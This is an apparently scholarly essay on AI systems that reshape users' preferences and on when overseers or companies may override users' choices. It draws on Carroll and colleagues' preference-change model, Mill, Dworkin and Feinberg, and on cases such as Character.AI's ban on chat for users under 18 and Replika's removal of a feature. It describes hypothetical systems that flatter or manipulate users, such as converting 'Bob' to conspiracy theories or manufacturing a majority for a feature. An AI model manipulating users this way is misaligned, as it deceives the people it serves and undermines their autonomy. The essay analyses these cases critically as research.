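| 7 | 511 |
| 15 | 676 |
| 52 | 951 |

The majority flips in week seven, by which time 211 of the 511 supporters are converts. The company has rigged no ballot and every user answers honestly, yet it would lose a vote in week six and win one a week later. Requiring two-thirds support would delay its win only until week 15.

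The company has the same incentive as the system that converted Bob. Suppose it scores each week as the number of users who get what they want minus the number who don't. Without the feature, it scores 700 − 300 = 400 every week. With the feature, it scores −400 in the first week and improves as opponents change their minds. After 41 weeks, its running total is higher with the feature than without it. A company that plans a year ahead and sincerely wants to please its users would therefore do best, by this measure, to introduce a feature that 70 per cent of them oppose.

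However, these figures could equally describe people coming to like a useful feature. If the feature were captions on videos, 5 per cent of the remaining opponents might discover each week that captions help on a noisy train, so the flip in week seven is not evidence of distortion. To identify distortion, an overseer would have to know how the system changed people's minds and whether those people would object if they understood how it had done so.

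The objectives that protect Bob don't work well here either. Judging by the original vote would keep captions off forever. If ParetoUD gave a veto to every state of mind that any of the 1,000 users could reach, one determined opponent could block the feature.

### Preferences about how preferences change

Asking people what kinds of change they accept would supply some of what the model lacks. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that any ethics of preference change needs meta-preferences. They distinguish wishes about which preferences to have from wishes about how preferences form. A woman might want to worry less about money but still object if a chatbot calmed her by hiding her overdraft. Carroll and colleagues think their model would capture autonomy better if a person could score moves from one state of mind to another.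 Diana could then give a high score to becoming energetic through nudges, and Bob could give a low score to becoming a conspiracy theorist.

But a system can change meta-preferences too. The converted Bob may say he is grateful for the change. If the company relies on his current meta-preferences, it rewards a system for making people approve of their own conversion. Relying on the ones he recorded when he signed up brings back the problem of lock-in, this time for meta-preferences. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. Someone who vaguely wishes she were less fond of soap operas may still love them, and her assistant shouldn't start hiding them.

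They also raise a problem with relying on reflective preferences. Definitions of what people "really" want usually require full information, calm and plenty of time. These conditions are themselves meta-preferences, and not everyone shares them. Some people feel that they learn what they want when they are more emotional, so an overseer who considers only what they want when calm has already taken a side on which preferences should count.

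Recorded meta-preferences are still useful, particularly when they concern methods rather than results. A new user can't predict what her political views will be in three years, but she can probably say now that she doesn't want software to flatter her into them. That instruction leaves her free to change her mind for other reasons.

### Limits on total influence

An overseer could instead limit how much a system changes people's preferences, whatever the direction. Kanwal and Tran's two caps limit Δ, the gap between a person's expected preferences and the baseline. One applies at each step, and the other sets a total budget. For the 1,000 users, if the preference is the share in favour and that share would have stayed at 30 per cent without the system, Δ is 0.035 after one week and 0.211 after seven. A cap of 0.2 at each step would have stopped the system just before it produced a majority.

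The caps have two odd effects. Kanwal and Tran present the cap on each step as a limit on speed, but Δ measures the whole gap from the baseline, not the latest movement. A lasting change therefore uses up some of the budget every week. By week seven, the sum of Δ for the 1,000 users is about 0.89. If the system had instead shifted the share by 3.5 points in the first week and then stopped, the sum would pass 0.89 in week 26. Over a long enough period, even a small permanent change will exceed any fixed budget, including a change that people are glad of. Second, because Δ compares expected preferences, it could be zero for a system that was equally likely to push a person in either of two opposite directions.

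Caps also do little to protect close votes. If 490 of the 1,000 users had favoured the feature at the start, the system would have needed to persuade only 11 more to produce a majority. Almost any cap loose enough to let an assistant be useful would allow that.

The main objection remains that caps limit the size of a change, not how it is brought about. Kanwal and Tran add other requirements, including *reflective endorsement*, under which a person must not come to regret what happened. But they judge regret by her preferences at the end of the period. The converted Bob regrets nothing, so his conversion would meet this requirement. Their rule against increasing factual error protects him better, since many conspiracy theories are false. But a system that changed only his tastes or moral views would not break that rule.

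### Weighing earlier and later selves

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asked how much a person should care about desires she no longer has or doesn't have yet. Richard Pettigrew answers in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that she should treat her past, present and future selves rather like members of a group, and choose by a weighted average of what they value. This avoids declaring one self the real one.

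The difficulty is where the weights come from. Let w be the weight on the original Bob and 1 − w the weight on the converted one. The average score per step is then

showing the content: −100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w

doing nothing: 10w − 100(1 − w) = 110w − 100.

The system does nothing only if w is more than 200/310, or about 0.65. With equal weights, it converts Bob. The theory leaves the weights largely open, so an overseer could get either result by adjusting them.

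One might object that the converted Bob shouldn't count at all, because he won't exist unless the system creates him, and nobody needs to satisfy a person who never exists. That protects Bob, but it would also exclude energetic Diana, who doesn't exist yet either. Another suggestion, which draws on Parfit's account of personal identity, is to give more weight to selves that share more of the present self's memories, plans and character. This is worse, because a system that manipulated Bob slowly would keep each version of him closely connected to the last, so the later Bob might get more weight than if the change had been sudden.

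Weighting doesn't prevent a manufactured majority either. If the company gave the original and current votes equal weight, the average would pass 50 per cent in week 17 instead of week 7. The extra weeks might be valuable if somebody used them to investigate.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that there is no definitive answer to what is best for a person whose preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends and children in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves, and societies hold elections although no voting method satisfies every reasonable condition. An overseer that accepts the lack of a definitive answer will look for a procedure that both the earlier and the later users could tolerate. It will also need to keep checking how the system changes people, since none of the formulas does this.

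### What would an overseer restore?

Those doubts also apply to a remedial override, which aims to undo a distortion that has already happened. Restoring the preferences people had at the start is often wrong, because some people would have changed their minds without the system. Suppose that 2 per cent of the remaining opponents would have been won over each week anyway, after hearing about the feature from friends. By week seven, 392 users would have been in favour instead of 511. Restoring the original 300 would therefore cancel 92 changes of mind that the system didn't cause. Without the system's help, a majority would still have formed in week 17, and 755 users would have favoured the feature after a year. Removing it then would overrule a majority that the system only enlarged.

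What people would have wanted without the system is a fairer baseline, but it is harder to establish. The company can estimate it properly only if it kept the feature from a random group of users from the beginning, and if those users did not pick up their views from the others. Even the meaning of "without the system" can be unclear, because a news feed has to put something first. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ranking stories by readers' votes as the equivalent of doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

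Sometimes users' earlier preferences should not be restored because they were harmful. If an assistant had used flattery to get a gambler to quit a habit that was ruining him, few people would want the company to restore the habit. An overseer might instead aim for the preferences users would have after informed reflection, but the further these are from preferences anyone actually held, the more the overseer relies on its own opinion of how users ought to think.

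These difficulties suggest that the overseer should only remove the cause of the distortion and let people form their views again, without aiming at any particular distribution of opinion. At the invented company, the overseer would end the flattery and keep the panel, but would not try to make anyone like the panel.

### Must the present users agree?

Current users will have to live with a remedial override, while their earlier selves can't complain if nothing is done. This is a strong reason to ask current users for consent. But the converted Bob will refuse, and if his refusal is decisive, nobody could undo a manipulation that had fully succeeded, though they could still undo a less thorough one.

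A company doesn't need a user's permission to stop flattering her, even if she enjoys it, because her claim to the assistant's help doesn't include a claim to be misled. But it does need her permission before it tries to change her mind back. In the DR-MDP, an attempt to undo a change is an action that moves θ like any other. If the company secretly fed Bob articles that debunked his theories, it would be treating him much as the first system did, even if its articles were much better.

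People may also accept a test more readily than a judgment that an assistant has distorted their wishes. A user who rejects that judgment might still agree to spend four weeks without the assistant's flattery and then decide whether she wants it back, since agreeing doesn't require her to admit she was wrong. If many users refuse the test, the company can run it with volunteers, though they may be more doubtful about the feature than other users.

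Consent matters most where the override would take away something people have built their lives around. The users who mourned GPT-4o had lost a working routine or something like a relationship, and their loss would have been real even if the model had caused the attachment in a way they would reject. If a couple met because a dating app invented a compatibility score to keep them subscribed, the app wronged them both, but nobody would see that as a reason to separate them. A person's present attachments can have value however they began, and their origin mostly affects what the company owes that person.

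Undoing a change can therefore harm someone a second time, after she has arranged her work, friendships or habits around it. The company can reduce the harm by giving long notice, letting her take her data elsewhere, and restoring what she lost in the original change, though restoring it is often impossible. If an assistant encouraged a woman to break with her sister, removing the assistant won't reconcile them, and she will also lose the assistant she had been talking to instead.

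### A pause and a new vote

A pause followed by a new vote is gentler than a permanent reversal because it leaves the decision with the users. The company suspends the suspected cause for a fixed period, explains why, and then asks everyone again. A pause works much better if it comes early. In week seven, the feature would lose its majority if 12 of the 211 converts changed back. After a year, 452 of the 651 converts (69 per cent) would have to change back. If an overseer waits until the evidence is overwhelming, a pause may no longer make any difference.

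In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) tested the effects of a pause from Facebook. They recruited users who were willing to leave for payment and randomly chose some to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, while the rest kept using Facebook. Those who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with friends and family. They reported greater wellbeing, knew less about the news and became less polarised in their political views.

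After the four weeks ended, people who had left Facebook continued to use it much less than the comparison group. They also put a lower value on access to it. Allcott and colleagues conclude that standard measures may overstate how much users benefit from Facebook, because they rely on valuations people gave while using it every day.

In this real case, preferences partly reversed after a break, which is one of the four signs of distortion but doesn't prove that Facebook had distorted them. Behaviour and preferences affect each other, as Franklin and colleagues point out, so four weeks of dinners with friends may have created new tastes instead of uncovering old ones. We can't tell from the experiment whether people judged better before the break or after it. But those who had left had recent experience of life both with and without Facebook, while most users had recent experience only of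 life with it, and that is a fair reason to take the leavers' later valuations seriously.

The pause in the trial also reduced participants' knowledge of the news, so a company that paused a news service just before a vote might make voters less informed. The trial's political results may not hold elsewhere. In a later and much larger trial led by Allcott, people left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election, and the effects on polarisation were close to zero, so a company should not assume that its users will change in the direction it expects.

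The participants had agreed to take part and were paid for it, and they left while most of their friends stayed. Suspending a feature for everyone is different because most users will not have agreed and nobody will miss out alone. A company could instead suspend the feature for a randomly chosen half of its users and compare the two halves' votes afterwards. It should tell both groups in advance how long the pause will last and what result would count against its suspicion. If the users who went without the feature still want it as much as the others do, the company has little reason left to call their preference a product of the system.

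## When may people be overruled to keep their own later choices open?

A pause and a new vote return the decision to users within weeks. Other overrides permanently remove an option because anyone who took it would have far fewer choices afterwards. The standard example comes from *On Liberty* (1859), where John Stuart Mill otherwise rejects interfering with adults for their own good.

### Selling oneself into slavery

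Mill noted that most civilised countries treated a contract to become a slave as void, and he agreed. He concluded that freedom cannot require that a person "should be free not to be free". We usually leave a person's voluntary choice alone out of respect for her liberty. Her choice is also evidence that she finds what she chose desirable, or at least bearable. Someone who stays in a job she could leave provides that evidence every day, but a slave's staying provides none, because he can't leave. By selling himself, he also gives up all the later liberty that was the reason for respecting his choices.

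The remedy is mild because courts only refuse to enforce the contract. Nobody punishes the man who signed it, and he can keep serving his master for as long as he likes.

Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism*, from the early 1970s, finds a gap in this argument. A slave's later obedience may not be evidence of what he wants, but the law interferes with his decision to sign the contract, which he made freely. He may even be right that signing serves his interests, for example if the price would pay for his daughter's operation. Dworkin thinks the real reason for voiding the contract is to preserve the man's liberty to make future choices. This gives a narrow principle, under which interference is justified only when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the same person.

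Even the narrow principle seems to justify overruling people too often, because most important choices close off others. A woman who has a child at 20 or spends ten years training as a surgeon gives up many other lives she could have led. Mill saw the problem. He thought his reasons applied well beyond slavery, but also that ordinary life continually requires people to accept limits on their freedom, and he didn't say which limits go too far.

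Dworkin tries to draw this line. He would consider restricting decisions that are far-reaching, potentially dangerous and irreversible, especially those that destroy the ability to make reasoned choices. Someone who takes up chess can predict that it will eat into her free time and be hard to give up, but it won't put her whole way of life at risk. Even addictive drugs may not always qualify, since a heroin user with a cheap and adequate supply might carry on with most of her plans. The surgeon's training clearly doesn't qualify, because she has used her ability to choose and still has it.

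A deeper disagreement concerns who owns a person's later freedom. Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, describes a view on which the present self has authority over the future one. Suppose young people take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. On this view, their future regret gives nobody a right to stop them. A person may give up her later freedom much as she may spend her savings, so Mill's exception needs the further premise that some of that freedom is not hers to give away now.

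For an AI developer, Mill's argument mainly supports refusing to make arrangements irrevocable. If a user wants to give an assistant permanent control of her bank account, with no way to cancel, the developer can offer the same service with a cancel button. Mill doubted that any agreement, except perhaps one about money, should be impossible to back out of. His argument gives the invented company little reason to keep its panel of opposing views. Users who lose the panel are much closer to the chess player than to the slave, because they can ask for it back or change assistants.

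### The unsafe bridge

Mill also described a man about to step onto a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, the official may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, the official should warn him and let him decide. Mill made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents clear thought.

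This is the model for soft paternalism, which leaves sufficiently voluntary choices alone. The philosopher Joel Feinberg worked out the details in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*. A fully voluntary choice is informed and free of coercion, compulsion and clouded judgement, and most choices fall somewhat short of that. A policeman who sees a man about to chop off his own hand may stop him, because hardly anyone would choose this voluntarily. But the man must then have the chance to show a tribunal that he is calm and competent and still wants to do it. The tribunal should judge only whether the choice is really his, not whether it is wise.

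Feinberg applied the standard to a patient who asks for a harmful drug:

- If the patient denies that the drug is harmful, he is mistaken about a fact. The doctor can refuse, because the patient isn't choosing what he thinks he is choosing.
- If he says that he wants to be harmed, there is a strong presumption that something is wrong, but evidence can rebut it.
- If he says that the pleasure is worth the risk, the state can't declare his philosophy of life unsound. The exception is a risk so absurd, such as a painful death after an hour's mild euphoria, that it casts doubt on whether he is choosing voluntarily.

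Arneson explains that Feinberg, in his later work, required a choice to be more voluntary when its possible harm was greater and harder to reverse. A soft paternalist can therefore scrutinise irreversible choices more closely without claiming to know what is good for anyone.

A developer could follow the same pattern. Suppose a user has been talking to an AI agent about her boss for five hours, and at three in the morning she tells it to send her resignation. The agent could wait until later that morning, ask again, and send it if she still wants to resign. A user who doesn't know that her assistant flatters everyone is like the man who doesn't know about the bridge. The company may tell her about the flattery and check that she has understood. If she still wants the panel gone, the company can't treat her answer as proof that she remains deceived.

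Critics fault soft paternalism both for interfering too much and for interfering too little. Arneson asks why, if self-rule matters so much, we shouldn't also protect rash choices made by people who are happy to be rash. A nation's sovereignty, by comparison, includes the right to base its policies on delusions. And if a person's good matters, it seems odd that no one may prevent a disastrous choice once it is voluntary enough.

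### Insult and substituted judgement

Many philosophers think paternalism is wrong even when it benefits the person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kantian critics hold that denying an adult her own decisions treats her as a means to her own good instead of as an end in herself. Seana Shiffrin argues in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) that paternalism is wrong because the paternalist substitutes his judgement for another person's on a matter that is properly hers to decide, thinking his own is better. On Shiffrin's account, this can be insulting even if he restricts nobody's liberty and isn't mainly concerned with the other person's welfare.

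Jonathan Quong also focuses on the motive in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). He argues that paternalism rests on a negative judgement about someone's ability to manage a decision about her own good, which fits badly with treating her as a free and equal citizen. An overseer can't escape this objection by saying that it wants to protect users' later freedom, because it may still be judging that they can't protect that freedom themselves.

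How insulting an override is depends on the reason for it. Saying that users can't handle disagreement is a judgement about their competence, while saying that the product misleads people without their noticing, including its developers, is mostly an admission about the product. Shiffrin's article also describes a reason for refusing that need not be paternalistic. A court may decline to enforce a grossly exploitative contract because it doesn't want to assist in exploitation, whatever it thinks of the victim's judgement. By the same reasoning, a developer may refuse to build a feature it considers exploitative, even if users ask for it, but it can't use this reason to stop them from getting the feature elsewhere.

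### The case for overruling voluntary choices

Sarah Conly gives a consequentialist defence of hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that research on biased reasoning shows that people often choose poor means to their own ends, and that information alone often doesn't help. She would therefore accept some coercion, including a ban on cigarettes, provided that it serves people's own long-term ends, works, does more good than harm and is the most efficient option. She also argues that respecting people doesn't require pretending that they reason better than they do.

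This is hard paternalism about means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls paternalism "weak" if it corrects only the means people choose, and "strong" if it also corrects their ends. A rule requiring helmets is weak if a motorcyclist values safety more than the wind in her hair, and strong if she doesn't. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* makes a related distinction between mistakes by a person's own standards and mistakes by somebody else's. But his internal standard includes the person's "true" or "ideal" self, so an overseer could still stretch it to cover whatever the overseer prefers.

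In *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005), Arneson attacks the idea that the right to choose always takes priority. He describes Feinberg as holding that it does, no matter how great the self-inflicted harm or how slight the coercion needed to prevent it. Arneson calls such absolutism fanaticism, since a seat-belt law and a theocracy both interfere with self-rule, but to very different degrees. He also points out that some people are better choosers than others through no merit of their own, so a policy of leaving everybody alone may suit the good choosers best.

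Conly's conditions would let a developer cap session length or keep a safeguard on despite users' informed objections, if trials showed that users then better achieved their own goals. But the evidence on AI systems is far weaker than the evidence on cigarettes, and a developer that profits from its product is a poor judge of benefits and drawbacks. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, set a useful minimum: an AI system assists someone only if it helps her advance plans and projects that matter to her. Help that ignores those plans risks becoming unjustified paternalism.

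### Rules that users set for themselves

Some people ask in advance to be restrained. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus knows what the Sirens' song will do to him, so he orders his men to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. Dworkin thinks the crew may refuse his later pleas even if he says he has changed his mind, since that is the change he wanted to guard against. Jon Elster made the story central to the study of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He argued that people who foresee their own weakness can rationally act now to limit what they will be able to do later.

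A developer could therefore offer locks. A user might tell her assistant to stop chatting after midnight, or never to help her contact a former partner, and to hold to this if she argues. *Positive Alignment* calls this kind of arrangement "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher goals, and contrasts it with having others define those goals for them. The locks should expire. Mill cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements about personal services should bind only for a limited time, and a lock with no end date would be a small version of the slavery contract. (Whether the earlier self deserves this authority over the later one is a separate dispute.)

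The fact that some people choose to bind themselves does not support binding others who never asked. An overseer might reply that sensible users would have asked, since Dworkin argues that rational people would take out "social insurance policies" against their own predictable failings. But Dworkin admits that disputes about what rational people would accept can easily become disguised disputes about values.

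### Preferences shaped by what is on offer

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster discussed the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He used the term *adaptive preferences* for cases like this, in which people stop wanting what they can't have through a process they don't notice or control. This process differs from deliberately training oneself to be content with less. It also differs from learning, because someone who has tried both options usually has a more stable preference, while the fox may want the grapes again as soon as he can reach them.

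When a preference is adaptive, meaning that someone has stopped wanting what they couldn't have, the natural remedy is to offer it to them. Suppose a blind user says she doesn't care about photographs, after years of using software that described them badly. A developer could add good descriptions, let her try them for a month and ask again, though she may still find photographs dull. Her adaptive preference would not justify taking away something she currently enjoys.

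Drawing on ideas like these, Cass Sunstein argued in *Preferences and Politics* (1991) that a democracy need not simply satisfy private preferences, because existing laws and opportunities helped form them. He gave three kinds of case in which a democracy may depart from those preferences, and each would allow a developer to do something different.

One ground is collective aspiration. People may watch comedies every evening but vote to fund serious broadcasting, because they judge differently as citizens than as consumers. A developer could therefore adopt a rule that its users had endorsed in a fair vote, even if usage fell. But this argument supports following the group's considered judgement, and the company has only its own opinion to set against the poll. If users confirmed the result after a proper debate, the argument would support removing the panel.

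Sunstein's second ground covers preferences that result from unjust or very limited opportunities. Like Elster's fox, these users need more options, which the developer could add or subsidise. The third ground is a conflict within one person over time, as in addiction, where each cigarette makes the next harder to refuse. Here a developer could add friction, stop sending reminders, or offer limits to everyone. But Sunstein wrote about democratic governments, and a company that applies his analysis of preferences lacks an elected legislature's authority to act on it.

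### One rule for people who chose differently

So far the argument has been about one person, but overseers usually decide for many. Mill objected to limiting the number of beer-houses to reduce temptation, because the limit treated working people as children and inconvenienced everyone on account of the few who would drink too much. He was more willing to regulate the sellers, because he thought their interest in encouraging excess was "a real evil" that justified restrictions which would otherwise violate liberty. This reasoning supports rules against features designed to prolong use, even where it doesn't support limits on users.

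Feinberg's followers can describe a law's restriction of people who choose freely as a by-product of protecting those who don't. Arneson discusses a law that makes walkers wear bright red in the hunting season. It protects people who would wear deer-coloured clothes without thinking, but it also restricts the few who would knowingly take the risk. Almost any ban could be defended this way, because almost any ban protects someone who isn't thinking. Arneson finds that he would still favour the law if every walker knew the danger, which suggests to him that the real reason for it was the walkers' own safety.

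Some invented numbers make the trade-off clearer. Suppose 1,000 users want to turn off the panel and reset button. Flattery has distorted the preferences of 200 of them, and the other 800 are choosing freely. If a ban on turning the features off spares each of the 200 a harm H and costs each of the 800 an amount C, it does more good than harm only if

200H > 800C, or H > 4C.

This sum leaves out the wrong of overruling people. Dworkin adapts a maxim from criminal law to say that it is better for two men to ruin themselves than for one to lose his liberty unjustly. Taken literally, the maxim would permit a ban only if it protected more than twice as many people as it wrongly restricted, so more than two-thirds of the 1,000 would have to be victims of distortion. In the trial imagined earlier, the company could show that flattery had changed the answers of at least 10 of every 70 objectors,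 or one in seven.

Other tools divide the burden differently.

| Tool | Effect on the 200 | Effect on the 800 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Little, once they find the switch | They get what they want at once | It mostly holds people who never get round to switching |
| Cooling-off period | Some reconsider | They wait | It catches impulses but not settled distortions |
| Setting chosen in advance | It protects those who chose it before the flattery began | None, unless they chose it too | Few people foresee the problem |
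| Uniform ban | It protects all of them, if it works | It overrules all of them | It can't tell the two groups apart |

A cooling-off period suits choices that people make in a passing state. Dworkin suggests waiting periods for suicide, and imagines requiring anyone who plans it to meet a board that has no power to forbid it. A day's wait would do little for someone changed by two years of flattery. The wait should be no longer than it takes to check the person's choice. Mill thought that a tax meant only to make drink harder to get differed from prohibition only in degree, and the same is true of a six-month cooling-off period.

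How much people lose by being overruled also matters. Dworkin contrasts requiring seat belts, which hardly affect driving, with banning mountain climbing, which could take away something central to a person's idea of herself. A reminder about opposing views is more like the seat belt, while closing a companion chatbot may be more like the climbing ban. A software company can often avoid imposing one rule on everyone by offering individual settings, but sorting users by how well they choose would require monitoring that many of them would hate.

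### Character.AI and users under 18

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat for people under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and said the limit would shrink. It also planned to offer them other features, such as interactive stories, and to add new checks on users' ages. A year earlier, the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida had sued the company, alleging that one of its chatbots had contributed to his suicide. The company pointed to questions from regulators and in news reports about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when its content filters worked.

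TechCrunch reported in November that teenagers on the company's Reddit forum had mixed reactions to the ban. Some were angry, while others were disappointed but thought the decision was right because they or people their age had become addicted. One was furious but also glad that the ban might end their addiction. The commenters were a self-selected group, but their reactions show that overruling a person can frustrate one of their wishes while serving another. The ban restrained these teenagers somewhat as the rope restrained Odysseus, although they, unlike him, hadn't asked for it beforehand.

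The decision is easier to defend than most overrides, because almost nobody applies the full case against paternalism to children. Dworkin describes a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later see their wisdom. The company's restriction also ends for each user at 18, when she can choose for herself. But a ban on everyone under 18 treats a careful 17-year-old who writes fiction with the characters like a lonely 13-year-old who talks to one all night. The company could have tried a strict daily limit or parental permission for older teenagers, and those who leave may switch to a less careful service. The trials described earlier also provide little direct evidence about minors; Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, for instance, studied adults. The case for the ban therefore rests on caution about a serious possible harm to people whose judgement is still developing, and the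 company should revise the age limit if better evidence appears.

Age checks also burden adults whom the system misclassifies as teenagers. They must prove their age or lose the feature, so the company owes them a quick and private way to correct the error.

### Replika's missing partners

In early February 2023, the company Luka removed erotic role-play from its companion chatbot, Replika, without warning users. Around the same time, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Some users had paid about $70 a year for a version of Replika that could act as a romantic partner. Many users said their companion's personality had vanished, some described grief, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services.

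In late March, Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, acknowledged how much the abrupt change had hurt people. The company let users switch back to the earlier version, but only if they had joined before 1 February.

Keeping children away from erotic content is a strong reason to check users' ages, but not to remove the feature from every adult. Luka published no evidence that the adults' choices were involuntary. Some may well have been dependent on the chatbot, in which case a soft paternalist could have justified a warning, an offer of limits or a gradual change. Abrupt removal didn't even protect vulnerable users, since they were the most likely to suffer from it.

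Mill argued that in personal relationships, someone who encourages another person to rely on him, and to stake part of her plan of life on his continuing to act in a certain way, takes on obligations that may be overridden "but cannot be ignored". Luka was in a similar position because it had sold people a relationship, so it owed them at least notice and a transition, even if it had good reason to end the feature. By partly restoring the feature, Luka recognised this reliance. The cut-off date makes more sense as an attempt to prevent new attachments while honouring old ones than as a judgement about competence, because an adult who joined on 2 February could choose as freely as one who joined in January.

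### Where defenders and critics can agree

Neither side needs to give up its theory to accept an override under the following conditions:

- The choice threatens the person's later ability to choose, and she would find it hard to reverse.
- Specific evidence suggests that the choice is not voluntary enough, or she asked for the restraint in advance.
- The overseer has to prove its case, and users don't have to prove that they are competent.
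- No milder measure would work. Dworkin would require the milder one even if it cost much more.
- The restriction ends once she shows that she understands the choice and still wants it. If she set the restraint herself, it ends on the date she chose.

Conly could accept such an override because it would probably do more good than harm, and Feinberg could accept it because it would establish whether the choice is really the person's own. It would also answer much of Shiffrin's and Quong's objection, since the overseer would be checking facts and correcting its own influence, without claiming to be a better judge of how to live. For children, both sides would accept longer restrictions on weaker evidence.

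Conly would still sometimes stop an adult who understands the risk, has had time to think and wants to go ahead, while Feinberg never would. The invented company could avoid that dispute for most of its users by leaving the panel on by default, explaining how the assistant may have influenced them, and letting anyone turn the panel off after a day's wait. It could keep the reset button in the settings menu for everyone, because a user who never presses it loses almost nothing.

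## May a majority be stopped from giving up its own power to choose again?

A man who signs Mill's slavery contract gives up only his own later choices, but a majority that votes to end voting also gives up the choices of the people it outvoted and of children who would have had a vote in ten years. The usual arguments for majority rule don't obviously justify this. If a result deserves respect because everyone had an equal say, those children will need an equal say too, and this vote would deny it to them.

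In 1936, the Dutch lawyer George van den Bergh argued that a democracy should tolerate parties that propose mistakes, because voters can correct almost any mistake at the next election. He made an exception for a decision to abolish elections, because nobody can vote to reverse it. In *Militant Democracy*, Rijpkema (2018) bases a modern theory of democratic self-defence on the same capacity for self-correction.

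One might reply that a people forbidden to abolish its democracy doesn't fully govern itself. Waldron allows that democratic principles might give us a reason to let a people experiment with dictatorship, although that wouldn't make the dictatorship democratic. Even if a vote for dictatorship has no democratic authority, anyone who wants to stop it still has to show that they have the authority to do so.

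### Militant democracy and the paradox of tolerance

Karl Loewenstein, a constitutional lawyer who had left Nazi Germany for the United States, named this kind of self-defence "militant democracy". Loewenstein (1937), in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I*, argued that fascism was a technique for taking power that depended on democratic freedoms. A fascist party wins seats legally, uses them to discredit parliament and paralyse its work, and builds a uniformed private army "for self-protection". By the time the government reacts, it fears a civil war. In Germany, after the election of September 1930, no constitutional amendment against the extremists could pass without their votes. In 1932 the government banned political uniforms in public, but the ban lasted less than two months.

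Loewenstein wanted democracies to pass a law against each of these devices, and he defended bans on parties and militias as well as limits on speech and assembly. He thought democracies should make every effort to survive, "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles".

Loewenstein also considered the objection that governments can't suppress ideas. Germany outlawed socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890, and the Social Democrats recovered as soon as the law lapsed. He replied that socialism was an idea, while fascism was only a technique. Relying on this answer is dangerous, since any government can claim that its opponents have no real convictions and only want power.

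The philosopher Karl Popper set a stricter condition for suppression in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that "unlimited tolerance must lead to the disappearance of tolerance", because intolerant people will destroy a society that won't defend itself. He thought suppression would be most unwise as long as argument and public opinion could keep the intolerant in check, though people often quote his paradox as a general licence to silence them. He claimed a right to use force if necessary, because the intolerant might refuse to argue and teach their followers to answer with fists or pistols.

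In the same note, Popper discussed a majority that chooses a tyrant. He valued democracy mainly as a way to remove bad rulers without bloodshed, so he saw no contradiction in supporting democracy and resisting that choice.

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen disagreed. He argued in 1932 that a democracy which uses force against the will of the majority has already stopped being one, and that democrats should stay loyal to their principles even when democracy is being lost. His position is consistent, but it offers little to the minority who voted to keep democracy.

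The collapse of German democracy is also weaker evidence for banning parties that keep to the law than supporters of militant democracy often suggest. *Three Models of Democratic Self-Defence* (Malkopoulou and Norman, 2019) cites research showing that the Nazis' rise depended on widespread intimidation and political violence, which a state can act against under ordinary criminal law.

### Clauses that no majority can amend

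*Entrenchment* means placing a rule beyond the reach of an ordinary majority. Most constitutions do this by requiring a larger majority for amendments. The German Basic Law of 1949 requires two-thirds of both legislative chambers. Article 79(3) also forbids some amendments however large the majority. These are amendments that would remove the country's federal structure, the principle of human dignity in Article 1, or the principles in Article 20, which define Germany as a democratic, social and federal republic under the rule of law.

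Schupmann, in *Militant Democracy and Political Liberalism*, explains how Article 79(3) works together with Article 21, which allows the Federal Constitutional Court to ban parties that seek to undermine or abolish "the free democratic basic order". A ban keeps anti-democrats out of office, and Article 79(3) invalidates what they enact if they get in. Article 79(3) also strengthens the case for a ban, because it would be hard to justify punishing a party for planning an amendment if parliament could lawfully amend anything.

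Hungary shows why a two-thirds requirement may not be enough. In 2010, the Fidesz party and its ally won about 53 per cent of the party-list vote, which gave them 68 per cent of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution. According to Schupmann, Fidesz used this power to redraw electoral districts in its own favour, weaken the courts, limit speech and give Christianity a constitutional privilege. It did much of this legally and with the continuing support of many voters.

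But an unamendable clause can protect too much. Article 79(3) prevents Germans from restoring a ceremonial monarchy or abolishing the federal states, although Denmark has a monarchy and no federal states and still holds free elections. Germans may have good historical reasons for these rules, but protecting later choices isn't one of them. That aim supports entrenching only what people need in order to change their minds, such as regular elections, free speech, the right to form parties and an honest count.

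Under Article 146, the Basic Law lapses if the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Lawyers disagree about whether a new constitution could drop the protected principles.

### Courts as referees

In many countries, courts decide which laws threaten later choices. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the American legal scholar John Hart Ely gave the best-known account of how a court could do this without imposing its own values.

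Ely developed a footnote in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938). In that case, the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on sending skimmed milk mixed with vegetable fat across state lines, because it was willing to leave most economic questions to legislatures. But in footnote four, the Court suggested that judges might look harder at some kinds of law:

- laws that appear to break a specific constitutional prohibition, such as one in the Bill of Rights
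- laws that restrict the political processes people would normally use to repeal bad laws
- laws aimed at religious, national or racial minorities, since prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" may stop ordinary politics from protecting them.

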